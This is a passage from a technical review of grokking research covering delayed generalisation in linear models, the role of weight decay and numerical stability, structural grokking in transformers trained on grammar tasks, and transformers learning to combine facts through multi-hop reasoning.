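The sudden rise in accuracy seen in grokking can also be an artefact of how researchers measure accuracy. Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, found this when they derived the full course of training for one linear model that learns to imitate another. In the two-weight example, the held-out answer moves smoothly towards 0 throughout, but its accuracy jumps from 0 to 100 per cent in a single step.

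Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found delays in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, which make predictions from the similarity between a new input and the training inputs. The linear case needed a carefully arranged setup, with two training points, three irrelevant inputs, and starting weights that were tiny on the useful input and large on the others. The Gaussian processes showed a delay with ordinary starting values. In both kinds of model, the delay disappeared when the researchers removed the penalty on complexity. They then added between 10 and 40 random bits to the inputs of small networks learning arithmetic modulo 7, and the delay grew roughly exponentially with the number of bits. So a delay can partly reflect how long a model takes to ignore irrelevant information.

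Other linear models generalise late with no penalty. Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models*, trained a classifier that separates two groups of points with a straight boundary. The training points nearest the boundary were mostly from one group, which pushed the boundary off centre. The offset equals the classifier's constant term divided by the length of its weight vector, and that length grows only with the logarithm of time, so the boundary returns extremely slowly. Vedantam and colleagues prove that the time it takes is at least exponential in the imbalance between the two groups.

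In the experiments by Vedantam and colleagues, the delay depended on which test points were used. On points very close to the boundary, accuracy rose, collapsed to 50 per cent and took between 100,000 and a million passes through the data to recover. On ordinary test points, it was nearly perfect within about 100 passes. They say that this is not grokking in its usual form.

### Evidence from the finished network

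A delay by itself is therefore not evidence that a model has found structure. A model can also find structure without a delay, as networks did when they learned sparse parity and small networks did when they learned modular division.

In modular arithmetic, the evidence for structure comes from the finished network. A linear model that receives the two numbers as separate symbols cannot represent the addition table. Averaged over the whole table, any such model gives the right answer the same score as the answer one higher, so it cannot prefer the right answer everywhere. A network that fills in nearly all the held-out entries correctly must therefore compute something that a linear model of this kind cannot. Nanda and colleagues also identified what their network computed, and showed that blocking the frequencies it used made its answers worse. The two-weight model has no similar structure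 to find, because it ends with one weight equal to the training answer and the other equal to zero.

The linear results suggest that the jump in accuracy, though dramatic, may be the part of the curve that is least informative about learning. In the network of Nanda and colleagues, the jump came during cleanup, which resembles the erasing of a useless starting weight in the two-weight model. The network had built its circuit over a long period before that, and the two-weight model has no counterpart to this period.

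Structure in the finished model does not show that gradient training is special either. Xu and colleagues cite work in which recursive feature machines grokked modular arithmetic. These kernel methods repeatedly re-estimate which features matter, without using a neural network or gradient descent.

### Grokking without weight decay

The best-known run of Power and colleagues, on division modulo 97, had no weight decay, so something else must have moved that network from its memorising solution to the rule. One candidate is the usual classification loss, which keeps falling as the scores of the right answers move further ahead of the rest. In linear classifiers, training on this loss turns the weights towards a maximum-margin solution, the kind that small weight decay favours in the theorem of Lyu and colleagues. The process is slow because the weights grow with the logarithm of time. The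 natural logarithm of 1,000 is 6.9 and that of 1,000,000 is 13.8, so the weights grow only as much in the last 999,000 steps as in the first 1,000.

When Lyu and colleagues trained a network on modular addition without weight decay, it eventually generalised perfectly, but without a sharp transition. Held-out accuracy in the division run also rose gradually. Margins are therefore a plausible explanation for the division result, though similar curves are weak evidence.

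*Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) describes a solvable linear classifier that generalises late without any penalty. The delay appears when the data are close to the threshold of being separable by a straight boundary. This result confirms that this kind of loss can cause a long delay by itself.

The lazy-to-rich account offers another explanation, because features can keep changing after a network has fitted its data even if nothing shrinks its weights. Unlike the argument from margins, this also covers networks trained on squared error. In Tian's analysis, without weight decay, the useful signal to the hidden layer fades once the output layer has fitted the data, so the hidden layer must learn enough before then. A high learning rate strengthens the early signal, and an optimiser that fits the data slowly makes it last longer. Tian cites reports of grokking without weight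 decay in both situations. In Tian's own experiments on modulus 71, with 40 per cent of the table used for training, networks grokked with a weight decay of 0.0002 but not without it.

Adaptive optimisers, which adjust the step size for each weight separately, can make the norm of the last layer grow sharply in repeated bursts. Vimal Thilak and colleagues (2022) named these bursts slingshots and linked this instability to the onset of generalisation. The solvable classifier groks without slingshots, so they can't be necessary in general.

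Many networks never grok without weight decay, and *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* attributes this to rounding. Suppose a network chooses between two answers and its logit for the right one is about 17 higher. Computing the right answer's probability then involves adding e^(−17) to 1, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds the sum to 1. The probability becomes exactly 1 and the loss exactly 0, so the example no longer contributes to the gradient. Once this happens to every training example, learning stops, even if the network has not learned the rule.

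The proposed remedy, StableMax, replaces e^x in the softmax formula with x + 1 when x is zero or more, and with 1/(1 − x) when x is negative. For logits of 17 and 0, the right answer now has a probability of 18/19, or about 0.95, so the example still contributes to the gradient. Another remedy removes the part of the gradient that points along the current weights. The rest still lowers the loss, but changes the direction of the weights instead of just scaling them up. Both remedies let networks grok without weight decay.

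Rounding therefore explains why grokking fails in some runs without weight decay, but not what favours the rule in the runs that succeed. Explaining that requires one of the other accounts, and it is still unclear which one applies to the division run.

*Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) reports grokking under two penalties other than weight decay. One is on the sum of the absolute weights and favours solutions that use few inputs. The other is a similar penalty on matrices and favours those built from few independent patterns. Grokking did not require large initial weights in either case. On the tasks that suited these penalties, ordinary weight decay did not produce grokking.

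The diagonal example shows how that can happen. If a plain linear model is trained on the inputs (2, 1) with the answer 4, weight decay leads it to the weights (1.6, 0.8), which give the answer 0.8 for (0, 1) however long training continues. A small penalty on the absolute values of the weights instead leads it close to (2, 0) and to the right answer, 0. This penalty helps only because it matches the rule, which here uses a single input. A weaker penalty distorts the final solution less but takes longer to act, so *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* recommends using the weakest practical penalty and training long after the model fits its data.

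## Training on sentences that fit two grammar rules

In modular arithmetic, the held-out sums come from the same table as the training sums. Grammar experiments can be a harder test, because two different rules can fit every training sentence and still disagree about new ones. The network's answers on the new sentences then show which rule it follows.

In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) built such a test from an invented fragment of English with a 75-word vocabulary. The network receives a statement followed by a marker that indicates whether to copy the statement or turn it into a question. English forms these questions by moving an auxiliary verb such as "does" to the front. The hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause, while the linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence, whatever clause it is in.

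*Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) compares a rule that moves the main auxiliary to the front of the sentence with one that moves the first auxiliary. Both rules turn "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait?", because the main auxiliary is also the first. They produce different questions from "My walrus who doesn't sing does move". Its subject is "my walrus who doesn't sing", so the main auxiliary is "does", but the first auxiliary is "doesn't".

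| Rule | Auxiliary moved | Resulting question |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | does | Does my walrus who doesn't sing move? |
| Linear | doesn't | Doesn't my walrus who sing does move? |

During training, the network copies statements like this but never turns them into questions. The test consists entirely of turning such statements into questions. A network scores 100 per cent if it follows the hierarchical rule and 0 if it follows the linear rule. Either rule gives 100 per cent on held-out sentences of the kinds seen in training. Networks often garble the rest of the question, so the usual score counts only whether the first word is right.

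In a second task, the network changes a sentence from past to present tense. "My zebra by the yaks swam" should become "my zebra by the yaks swims", because the verb must match the subject, "zebra". A linear rule that matches the verb to the nearest noun gives "swim". In the training examples, the two nouns are always both singular or both plural, so the two rules give the same verb.

The question task comes from linguistics, where Noam Chomsky argued that children must have an inborn bias towards the hierarchical rule, because they learn it despite rarely hearing questions that would rule out the linear one. Researchers can train a neural network with no grammar built in to see which rule a more general learner would adopt.

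### Early failures

McCoy and colleagues first tested recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and update a running summary. They trained 100 copies of each of nine designs. Two designs mostly followed the hierarchical rule on questions, with median scores of 78 and 64 per cent. Both scored 0 on tense, so their success on questions can't have come from a general bias towards hierarchy. Scores also varied widely with the random seed, from 17 to 90 per cent on questions for one design.

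Only one design followed the hierarchical rule on both tasks, scoring 99 and 94 per cent. Its wiring matched the correct phrase structure of each sentence, and its scores fell to 5 and 7 per cent when it was given incorrect structures. An ordinary recurrent network could learn either rule for questions perfectly when the training examples distinguished them, but it did not follow the hierarchical rule when the examples fitted both.

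Transformers seemed to do no better. Jackson Petty and Robert Frank (2021) and Aaron Mueller and colleagues (2022) both concluded that transformers trained from scratch generalise linearly.

### Training for longer

*Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) attributes these failures partly to stopping training too soon. The earlier studies had ended training when accuracy on familiar kinds of sentence stopped improving. Both rules give perfect accuracy on those sentences, so measuring it cannot reveal a later change from one rule to the other.

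Murty and colleagues trained transformers with two to ten layers for 300,000 steps, using ten random seeds for each depth. At the best depth, average accuracy on the test questions was below 40 per cent when the earlier studies would have stopped, and rose to nearly 90 per cent by the end. On the tense task, it rose from below 50 to nearly 80 per cent. They called this delayed improvement structural grokking.

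Networks of middle depth succeeded with most seeds, while very shallow and very deep ones rarely or never did. The earlier studies had used either one to three layers or 12, which may also have contributed to their failures.

Unlike grokking in arithmetic, this late improvement is on a kind of question that training left out. Before the improvement, the network already answered nearly all held-out sentences of familiar kinds correctly, so it had done more than memorise its training examples, although Murty and colleagues describe the change as one from memorisation to generalisation.

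The researchers also looked for a property of the network that would distinguish the successful depths. They measured tree-structuredness, which is how closely a tree-shaped computation can approximate what the transformer does with a sentence. In such a computation, the network would combine "my" with "walrus", then the result with "who doesn't sing", and so on. The score rose during training at every depth they examined and was highest at the depth that generalised best. The weight norm also rose at every depth, so it didn't distinguish success from failure. In arithmetic runs with weight decay, by contrast, the norm usually falls before grokking.

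Even the networks that failed the test developed trees close to the correct phrase structure. A network can apparently process a sentence in roughly the right groups without using those groups to form a question. Murty and colleagues compared only three depths on each task and did not directly change a network's tree-structuredness, so they can't tell whether it causes the improvement.

### What the network has to predict

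Ahuja and colleagues offer another explanation for the early failures. They trained transformers with five objectives, each defining the loss in a different way:

- In language modelling, the network predicts every word of the statement and the question from the words before it.
- In sequence-to-sequence training, one part of the network reads the statement and another predicts the question.
- In prefix language modelling, a single network reads both, but only its predictions for the question count.
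- In classification, it picks the auxiliary that should come first.
- In cloze completion, it fills in missing auxiliaries.

For the sentence about the walrus and the dogs, language modelling trains the network on 21 predictions, including the punctuation and the marker, while sequence-to-sequence training uses only the ten in the question.

The five tasks were forming questions in English, forming questions in German, changing tense, turning active sentences into passive ones, and choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. Language modelling was the only training objective that gave strong hierarchical generalisation on all five. It averaged about 75 per cent over five seeds on English questions and on tense, and some seeds reached 100 per cent. The earlier transformer studies had used sequence-to-sequence training. On English questions, that objective still failed after 300,000 steps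 and at many network sizes, so stopping too soon does not fully explain the failure.

Ahuja and colleagues trained a recurrent network as a language model, and it also generalised hierarchically on questions. This weakens the earlier conclusion that recurrent networks need tree structure built in. But training a network to predict the statement as well as the question is not always necessary. Three of five 12-layer networks trained by prefix language modelling, which does not train them to predict the statement, scored perfectly on English questions. This objective could also match language modelling on German questions and passives.

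### Passing the test without the rule

Sequence-to-sequence training scored nearly as well as language modelling on the tense test, but this doesn't show that the network used phrase structure. The subject is always the first noun in these sentences, so a network can pass by making the verb agree with the first noun. It would correctly change "swam" to "swims" in "my zebra by the yaks swam" because "zebra" comes first.

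Ahuja and colleagues found signs that the sequence-to-sequence network had taken such a shortcut. Its tree-structuredness stayed low throughout training, while the language model's rose. They also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify each word's grammatical category, such as "singular noun", from the networks' last layer. The probes were 99 per cent accurate on the language model and 50 per cent on the sequence-to-sequence network. This evidence is indirect, because the language model may not use these categories, and they are only one part of phrase structure. But it shows that two networks with similar test scores can differ greatly in their internal representations.

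A stricter score gives better evidence on the agreement task. Some sentences contain several verbs with different subjects, so Ahuja and colleagues counted a sentence as correct only if the network got every verb right. A network that always made verbs agree with the first noun would score 33 per cent, and their language models scored much higher.

A network could take a shortcut on questions too, by moving the second auxiliary whenever "who" or "that" comes before the first one. This would give the right first word for every test question. It also fits the training questions, in which "who" and "that" never come before the first auxiliary. Nothing in the training questions would teach this shortcut, but a correct first word cannot rule it out.

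Results also depend on whether researchers score only the first word or the whole question. To get the whole question right, a network must move the right auxiliary, leave the other one in place and reproduce the rest of the sentence. DuSell and Cotterell (2025), in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, found that an ordinary transformer preferred the hierarchical rule when they scored the first word and the linear rule when they scored the whole question. They then gave the transformer a stack, a form of memory that retrieves the most recently stored item first. This suits nested phrases, because the phrase that opened last has to close first. The best version, which can keep track of several possible analyses at once, matched the hierarchical rule on the whole question 32 per cent of the time, compared with a typical 0 per cent in earlier work. It still preferred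 the linear rule on a version of the tense task.

DuSell and Cotterell used small networks and did not train them far beyond the usual stopping point, so longer training might have improved the full questions the ordinary transformer produced. But Murty and colleagues' high scores on questions are for only one word of each question, so they don't show that the networks could carry out the whole transformation.

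### Both rules in one network

A score of 30 per cent on the test questions could come from a network with half-formed versions of each rule, or from one that contains both rules. To find out which, Ahuja and colleagues pruned trained networks, switching off some attention heads and leaving all other weights unchanged. They chose which heads to keep in three ways. The first used only the training examples, to find a smaller version of the full network. The second used 100 of the test questions to look for a part of the network that follows the hierarchical rule. The third looked for a part that fits the training examples but gets those 100 questions wrong.

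After 15,000 steps, the full network scored 30 per cent on the test questions, and the version pruned on the training examples alone scored 23 per cent. But a set of heads that followed the hierarchical rule scored 100 per cent, and a set that followed the linear rule scored 0 while still answering familiar questions perfectly. The linear part could be found from about step 6,000 and the hierarchical part from about step 9,000, when the full network still scored only 5 per cent. Both remained until the end of training, even as the full network came to follow the hierarchical rule more closely. Memorising and periodic units coexisted in a similar way in arithmetic networks trained on some wrong answers.

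Choosing heads is a kind of training, so it might create a rule instead of uncovering one. The same procedure failed on untrained networks, which is some evidence against this, but it isn't conclusive because an untrained network has few useful parts to choose from. A better check was to add 10,000 training questions that fit only the hierarchical rule. The network then generalised perfectly within a few thousand steps, and a search over 128 pruning settings found no part that followed the linear rule. Similarly, when the added examples fit only the linear rule, no part that followed the hierarchical rule could be found.

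Networks with only one head per layer averaged about 70 per cent on the test questions, but on average pruning found neither rule in them. They may mix the rules within single heads, or use some other rule.

### Which grammar is simpler?

A network can end up preferring the hierarchical rule even though the linear one sounds simpler. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that when a network has to predict whole sentences, its preference depends on which rule belongs to the simpler grammar for all of them. They tested this idea with a Bayesian method that Amy Perfors and colleagues used in 2011 to study how children might learn grammar.

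The method scores each candidate grammar G on the training data D:

log P(G | D) = log P(G) + log P(D | G) + constant

The first term on the right, the prior, is higher for simpler grammars, because every symbol and rule lowers it. With the settings Ahuja and colleagues used, each extra symbol for a type of phrase halves the prior, and the rules for that symbol lower it further. The second term, the likelihood, measures fit, or how probable the grammar makes the sentences that occur. A list of all the training sentences fits very well but is long, while a very loose grammar is simple but fits badly because it spreads its probability over a vast number of sentences that never occur.

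Ahuja and colleagues applied this to the agreement task, replacing words with their categories. "The walrus sings" becomes the pattern "determiner, singular noun, intransitive verb". They compared four grammars. The hierarchical grammar builds phrases and makes each verb agree with its subject. The linear grammar produces a sentence from left to right and makes each verb agree with the nearest noun. A third grammar just lists the training patterns, and a fourth lets any category follow any other. In the table, scores closer to zero are better:

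| Grammar | Simplicity, 120 patterns | Fit, 120 patterns | Total, 120 patterns | Total, 12 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | −367 | −639 | −1,006 | −203 |
| Linear | −619 | −616 | −1,235 | −220 |
| List of patterns | −4,567 | −574 | −5,141 | −311 |
| Any order | −58 | −2,297 | −2,355 | −172 |

The list gives each of the 120 patterns a probability of 1/120, so its fit is 120 × ln(1/120), or about −574. The hierarchical grammar fits less well because it can produce 180 patterns, so some of its probability goes to the 60 that are absent from the training data. It makes up for this by being far simpler than the list. It also scores higher overall than the linear grammar, with 23 points less for fit but 252 more for simplicity. It needs only 25 phrase symbols and 38 rules, compared with the linear grammar's 41 and 63, because it can define a phrase once and use it in several places.

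The team then trained transformers on 50,000 sentences made from the same patterns. With 120 patterns, the models followed the hierarchical rule almost perfectly. With 12, they got about half of the test verbs right, which shows no preference for either rule. This is consistent with the method's result for 12 patterns, where neither rule's grammar had the best total.

That agreement is weaker than it sounds. The hierarchical grammar still scored higher than the linear one on 12 patterns, so comparing only those two would have wrongly predicted a hierarchical preference. The highest score went to the grammar that allows any order, which poorly describes a network that has learned its training sentences. A computer search for better grammars gave a more plausible account. It started from the hierarchical grammar for 12 patterns and merged symbols until it had a grammar that outscored all the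 others but also produced sentences that follow the linear rule, so a learner with that grammar would have no clear preference.

Ahuja and colleagues checked 49 combinations of settings and found that the ranking of the main grammars did not depend on the exact penalty for complexity. But they compared only two datasets on one task, and the linear grammar did not rank first on either. They present the result as a correlation and do not claim that transformers contain such grammars or calculate these scores.

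### Which sentences, and which seed

If simplicity over the whole dataset matters, the copied statements should matter too, even though they involve no questions. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) changed these statements while keeping the training questions the same, and trained 50 networks on each version. Some statements were centre-embedded, with a clause interrupting the main one, as in "My walrus who doesn't sing does move". In others, the extra clause came at the end.

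None of the 50 networks learned the hierarchical rule when the training data had no copied statements, or only statements with the clause at the end. When the only copied statements were centre-embedded, the networks strongly favoured the rule. Qin and colleagues attribute this to the demands of predicting the next word. After "the newts that my walrus does see", the next auxiliary has to be "do" or "don't" to agree with "newts", although "walrus" is nearer. Representing phrases helps a network track such relations, and it can then use those representations to form questions.

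The training questions fit both rules, but the training set as a whole contains evidence for hierarchy. This makes the success of transformers less mysterious and arguably more interesting, since the network carries over structure from one task to another. It may also help explain why language modelling works best, because that objective makes the network predict the statements, while sequence-to-sequence training lets it copy them word for word.

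The mixture of statements also affected reliability. Accuracy on familiar sentences was stable in every run, but accuracy on the test questions often rose and fell throughout training. The runs that settled ended at 100 or 0 per cent. When a tenth of the statements had the clause at the end and the rest were centre-embedded, some seeds produced stable runs at 100 per cent and others produced stable runs at 0. An average such as 75 per cent can therefore combine results from networks that follow opposite rules, and the score of an unstable run depends on when training stops.

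Variety mattered separately from the type of sentence. Qin and colleagues kept the number of centre-embedded statements at 50,000 but varied how many different sentence structures they contained:

| Different structures | Typical result |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | Stable training; the rule works only for structures seen in training |
| About 5 to 20 | Unstable training |
| 50 or more | Stable training; the hierarchical rule works generally |

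They conclude that structural grokking happens when some training sentences favour one rule and some favour the other, and that without this conflict a network learns one rule straight away. Ahuja and colleagues' networks succeeded quickly after 10,000 clear examples were added, which fits this view. If it is right, the delay comes from mixed evidence in the data and is not a necessary stage in learning grammar.

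### From invented grammars to natural text

These experiments used vocabularies of about 70 words, a few sentence types and many passes through the same data. Natural text is far more varied, which should favour the hierarchical rule, but centre-embedded sentences are rarer there and the evidence for the rule is more scattered.

Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, trained transformers on 10 to 100 million words of speech and simple writing, roughly what a child might encounter. They checked whether the models gave a higher probability to a correct question than to an incorrect one that follows the linear rule. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The transformers scored 52 to 56 per cent and did not improve with more data. Simple models that only count runs of up to five words scored 57 to 61 per cent when trained on text without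 the clearest examples of the hierarchical rule. The transformers' small advantage over guessing is therefore weak evidence that they had learned the hierarchical rule.

Models trained on far more text do much better. GPT-2, which has the same architecture as most of these transformers but was trained on 40 gigabytes of text, scored 79 per cent, and GPT-5.4 scored over 90. But the training text of both models probably contained many questions that only the hierarchical rule explains, so their scores don't show which rule they would have learned without such examples. Yang and colleagues also stopped training their own models once accuracy on held-out text levelled off, and stopping at that point had hidden structural grokking in the earlier studies. Longer training might have raised the scores, and *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues,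 2026) reports delayed learning of grammar during training on natural text.

Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) came closer to the original design in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* They removed from Wikipedia the sentences that distinguish subject agreement from nearest-noun agreement, along with deeply nested ones. Models trained on the filtered English text chose the right verb form 56 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Qin and colleagues' results would predict a score near chance, because the filtering removes the kind of sentences that led their networks to the hierarchical rule.

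A further experiment tested whether evidence from one language helps with another. The first round of training included the informative sentences again, and the second round, on English, left them out. Accuracy rose by 5.5 points when the first round was also in English, and by 0.5 to 1.7 points when it was in German, Russian or Japanese.

Yamaguchi and colleagues also repeated the English version with a new set of symbols in the second round, so that even "the" became an unfamiliar token. The grammar was identical, but the gain shrank to 0.8 points. When the two rounds shared just 1,000 tokens, the gain returned to 5.8. A hierarchical rule that was independent of particular words should have carried over more easily. However, they froze the transformer's layers during the second round, so the model could adapt only by learning how to represent the new tokens. The model may have kept the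 rule but had no good way to connect the new words to it.

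## Training on facts that must be combined

Networks that have to combine facts show a similar gap between having a procedure and being able to use it on new material. Someone who knows that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964 can complete the sentence "Barack's wife was born in". The two known statements are atomic facts, the completed sentence is an inferred fact, and Michelle is the bridge entity that links the two atomic facts. A language model could write "Michelle" before giving the year. Latent reasoning is harder because the network has to give the year without writing that intermediate step.

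### An invented world

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, invented a world of 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity had 20 of the relations, each leading to a randomly chosen entity, which made 40,000 atomic facts. The network received an entity and either one relation, for an atomic fact, or two relations to follow in order, for an inferred fact. It had to predict the final entity. Every entity and relation was an arbitrary symbol, so the network could not use outside knowledge.

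Wang and colleagues picked 2,000 of the facts at random as isolated facts, which appeared in training as atomic facts but never as part of an inferred fact. Chaining the other 38,000 with one another gives roughly 720,000 inferred facts. In the main run, the network trained on 273,600 of these, or 7.2 for each of the 38,000 facts. An in-distribution test used other chains of the same 38,000 facts, and an out-of-distribution test used chains made entirely of isolated facts.

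The network was an eight-layer transformer trained from scratch. Its training accuracy passed 99 per cent after about 14,000 steps. Its accuracy on unseen combinations of the 38,000 facts had not exceeded 9.2 per cent by then, but it kept rising and became almost perfect after about 50 times as many steps. Accuracy on chains of isolated facts was still zero after 2 million steps, although the network could recall each fact separately. Larger networks showed the same pattern in fewer steps.

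### Two lookups at different depths

Wang and colleagues examined the network with the logit lens and causal tracing. The logit lens applies the network's output step to an intermediate state, which shows what the network would answer if it stopped there. Causal tracing tests whether a state affects the answer. The researchers ran the network on a question, ran it again with one input symbol changed, copied a single internal state from the altered run into the original, and checked whether the answer changed.

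After grokking, the network answers a question such as "Barack, wife, born in" in two stages:

1. The first five layers look up Barack's wife and leave "Michelle" in the state at the position of "wife". At the position of "born in", they mostly just carry the relation forward.
2. The last three layers combine "Michelle" with "born in" and look up the year.

When the network had only just fitted its training data, "Michelle" could already be read from the state after layer 5, but replacing that state rarely changed the answer. The state's influence on the answer grew during grokking. Apparently the network first memorised answers to whole questions, and only later built a second lookup that used the bridge entity.

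This design explains the failure on isolated facts. Each layer of an ordinary transformer has its own weights, so the network must store a fact everywhere it needs to look that fact up. The lower layers can find the year when the question is just "Michelle, born in". But in the longer question, "Michelle" emerges only after those layers have finished, so the upper layers need their own copy of her birth year. Training on chains forces the network to make such copies, but no training example requires a second copy of an isolated fact. Wang and colleagues confirmed that on chains of isolated facts, the state after layer 5 still held the right bridge entity and only the second lookup failed.

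A comparison task supports this explanation. The network learned attributes of 1,000 entities, such as their ages, and had to say how two entities compared. It grokked this task and also succeeded on facts that had never appeared in a training comparison. The network looks up both facts in parallel in the lower layers, so one copy of each is enough. The task is also easier because the test probably reused pairs of values from training, even though its entities were new to comparisons. There were 20 attributes with 20 possible values each, which allows 8,000 combinations of an attribute and two values, and training included about 16 comparisons for each combination.

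In a harder version, Wang and colleagues left the held-out values out of the training data and included only some comparisons between those entities and others. The network still compared held-out entities with one another at 99.3 per cent accuracy, against 33.3 per cent for guessing. It had inferred most of the missing values from the comparisons, and it could not have obtained them by storing each training example separately.

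### Counting stored facts

Wang and colleagues explain the delay by circuit efficiency, using the number of facts a solution must store as a rough measure of its cost. A network that memorises stores every atomic fact and every inferred fact in its training data: 38,000 + 273,600 = 311,600. A network with two lookups stores each atomic fact at most twice, or 76,000 in total. (The 2,000 isolated facts add the same amount to both.) Adding more inferred facts makes memorising more expensive but leaves the limit for the two-lookup solution unchanged:

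| Inferred facts per atomic fact | Stored when memorising | Stored with two lookups, at most | Memorising costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 | 243,200 | 76,000 | 3.2 times as much |
| 7.2 | 311,600 | 76,000 | 4.1 times as much |
| 18 | 722,000 | 76,000 | 9.5 times as much |

As predicted, networks generalised sooner when the ratio of inferred to atomic facts was higher. At a ratio of 18, accuracy on unseen combinations reached 96.7 per cent before the network had finished fitting its training data. But at that ratio the training set contained about 95 per cent of all possible combinations, so few were left to test.

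The amount of data had little effect by itself. When Wang and colleagues fixed the ratio at 9 and changed the number of entities, the gap between the training and test curves, measured in passes through the data, stayed about the same. Doubling the entities doubles the atomic facts, so both solutions must store twice as much and neither gains an advantage. Wang and colleagues conclude that the make-up of the data matters and that theories based on a critical dataset size need correcting. The conflict with Varma and colleagues is smaller than this suggests. In modular addition, extra training sums don't add to what the rule has to store, whereas extra entities bring new facts that the rule must store too. If the number of entities stays fixed, raising the ratio means adding data.

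A constant ratio may not always be enough. Chang and colleagues measured how many examples networks needed to generalise almost perfectly on a two-step task built from random tables. The requirement grew in proportion to the number of symbols raised to the power of 2.26. Doubling the symbols made the tables four times as large but required 4.8 times as many examples, so the ratio of examples to table entries had to rise by about a fifth. The exponent was the same for networks of 68 million and 1.5 billion weights, and it falls between 2 and 2.5, the range that Chang and colleagues derived for a pure pattern matcher. Wang and colleagues' task grows differently, though, because each entity kept 20 relations however many entities there were.

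### Which lookup fails

A chain of two isolated facts could fail at either lookup. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, used the same kind of world but also tested chains that mixed isolated facts with ordinary ones:

| First fact | Second fact | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | Learned after a delay |
| Isolated | Ordinary | Learned later still |
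| Ordinary | Isolated | Never learned |
| Isolated | Isolated | Never learned |

An isolated fact can serve as the first step in a chain because a transformer of this kind reads from left to right. When it reaches "wife" in "Barack, wife", its state is the same whether or not another relation follows. Training on the fact alone therefore shapes the state from which the chain begins. Ye and colleagues call this success illusory because it relies on that overlap. That seems too harsh, since the network does answer new chains correctly. But the ability is fragile, since it appeared when 20 per cent of the facts were isolated but not when half were.

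They also removed certain facts from second place in all the training chains but left them in first place. The network then failed on the unseen chains that needed those facts in second place, and its other answers were unaffected. The more often a fact had appeared in second place during training, the sooner the network could use it there in new chains. The network did not need atomic facts to learn ordinary chains. When trained only on inferred facts, it still learned to answer new combinations, though it took longer.

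Ye and colleagues could read the bridge entity from the state after layer 5 in 92 per cent of ordinary cases while the network was still memorising and could not yet use it. Moving that state into a different question gave a better indication. If the network had found Michelle, putting the state into a question about someone else's birthplace should produce Michelle's birthplace. This worked only after the network had begun to generalise, when the states it produced for Michelle from different facts had become similar.

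Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found the same pattern of successes and failures and tested the explanation. On atomic facts, a simple linear formula could predict the final state from the state after layer 5 almost perfectly, so the upper layers were only converting a finished answer into output. The same kind of formula did much worse on chains. Zhang and colleagues then trained only the upper layers on isolated facts, feeding them internal states instead of symbols. This extra training used no inferred facts, but accuracy improved substantially on chains with an isolated fact in second place. This is good evidence that the model had failed on those chains because its upper layers lacked a usable copy of the fact.

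### Changing the training data

Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, got an ordinary transformer to combine isolated facts by also showing it every atomic fact in a second format. This format used a meaningless placeholder to move the relation to the position it would occupy in the second half of a chain. After the usual delay, the network answered chains of isolated facts perfectly. Their main experiments used a small world of 200 entities and 20 relations, but they show that a transformer with separate weights in each layer can succeed.

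The second format was not enough by itself. The network failed on chains of isolated facts when Venuto and Venuto used the format only for those facts. It failed on every kind of chain when they used the format for all facts but removed the inferred facts from training. The network apparently needed ordinary facts in both formats to connect the procedure it learned from chains with facts it had seen only in isolation.

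Networks can also answer new chains correctly using a much cruder solution. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, trained networks on atomic facts and on trivial examples in which each bridge entity leads to itself. Although training contained no inferred facts, the networks answered two-step questions almost perfectly in the simplest version of the task. A one-layer model that only adds up scores from each input symbol did so too. It had formed a direct link from subject to answer, as if "Barack" pointed to 1964.

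Such a link works less well when each subject leads to several answers through different relations. As Lin and colleagues increased the number of first relations from one to nine, the accuracy of both the one-layer model and a standard transformer fell together, which suggests that the transformer used the same shortcut. Venuto and Venuto tried the trivial examples without inferred facts on their more complex task and saw no generalisation.

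### Using the same layers twice

A transformer can avoid needing two copies if it runs the same layers twice. The first pass finds Michelle, and the second can look up her birth year where the network stored the atomic fact. Wang and colleagues tried this by making the last four layers of their network share weights with the first four. The network learned to answer chains of isolated facts, though much later than ordinary chains. Zhang and colleagues made the same change and saw the same benefit.

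Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, compared different numbers of passes through a block of four layers. With one pass, the network never combined isolated facts. With two, it learned to do so after about 7,000 epochs, and with four, after about 2,000. An ordinary eight-layer transformer does as much computation as two passes through the block, but it failed however long it trained. The looped networks first memorised, then generalised to ordinary chains, and finally to isolated facts.

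Kohli and colleagues also trained looped networks on longer and longer chains. The network whose number of passes varied during training needed over 1.3 million steps to master chains of up to four facts, but few more to master chains of up to 19. Extra passes at test time let networks handle longer chains than they had trained on. With training chains of up to 12 facts, a network trained with six passes reached 14 facts, and one trained with eight reached 19. Too many passes made the answers worse.

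In an earlier version of this experiment, networks seemed to follow chains of 80 facts. But when Kohli and colleagues swapped internal states between questions, they found that the answers depended mainly on the last few relations. In a random world, the same relation can lead from several entities to one, so chains with different starting points tend to merge, and the last few relations can largely determine the answer. They removed this shortcut by ensuring that no relation led from two entities to the same one. The result of up to 19 facts comes from this stricter version.

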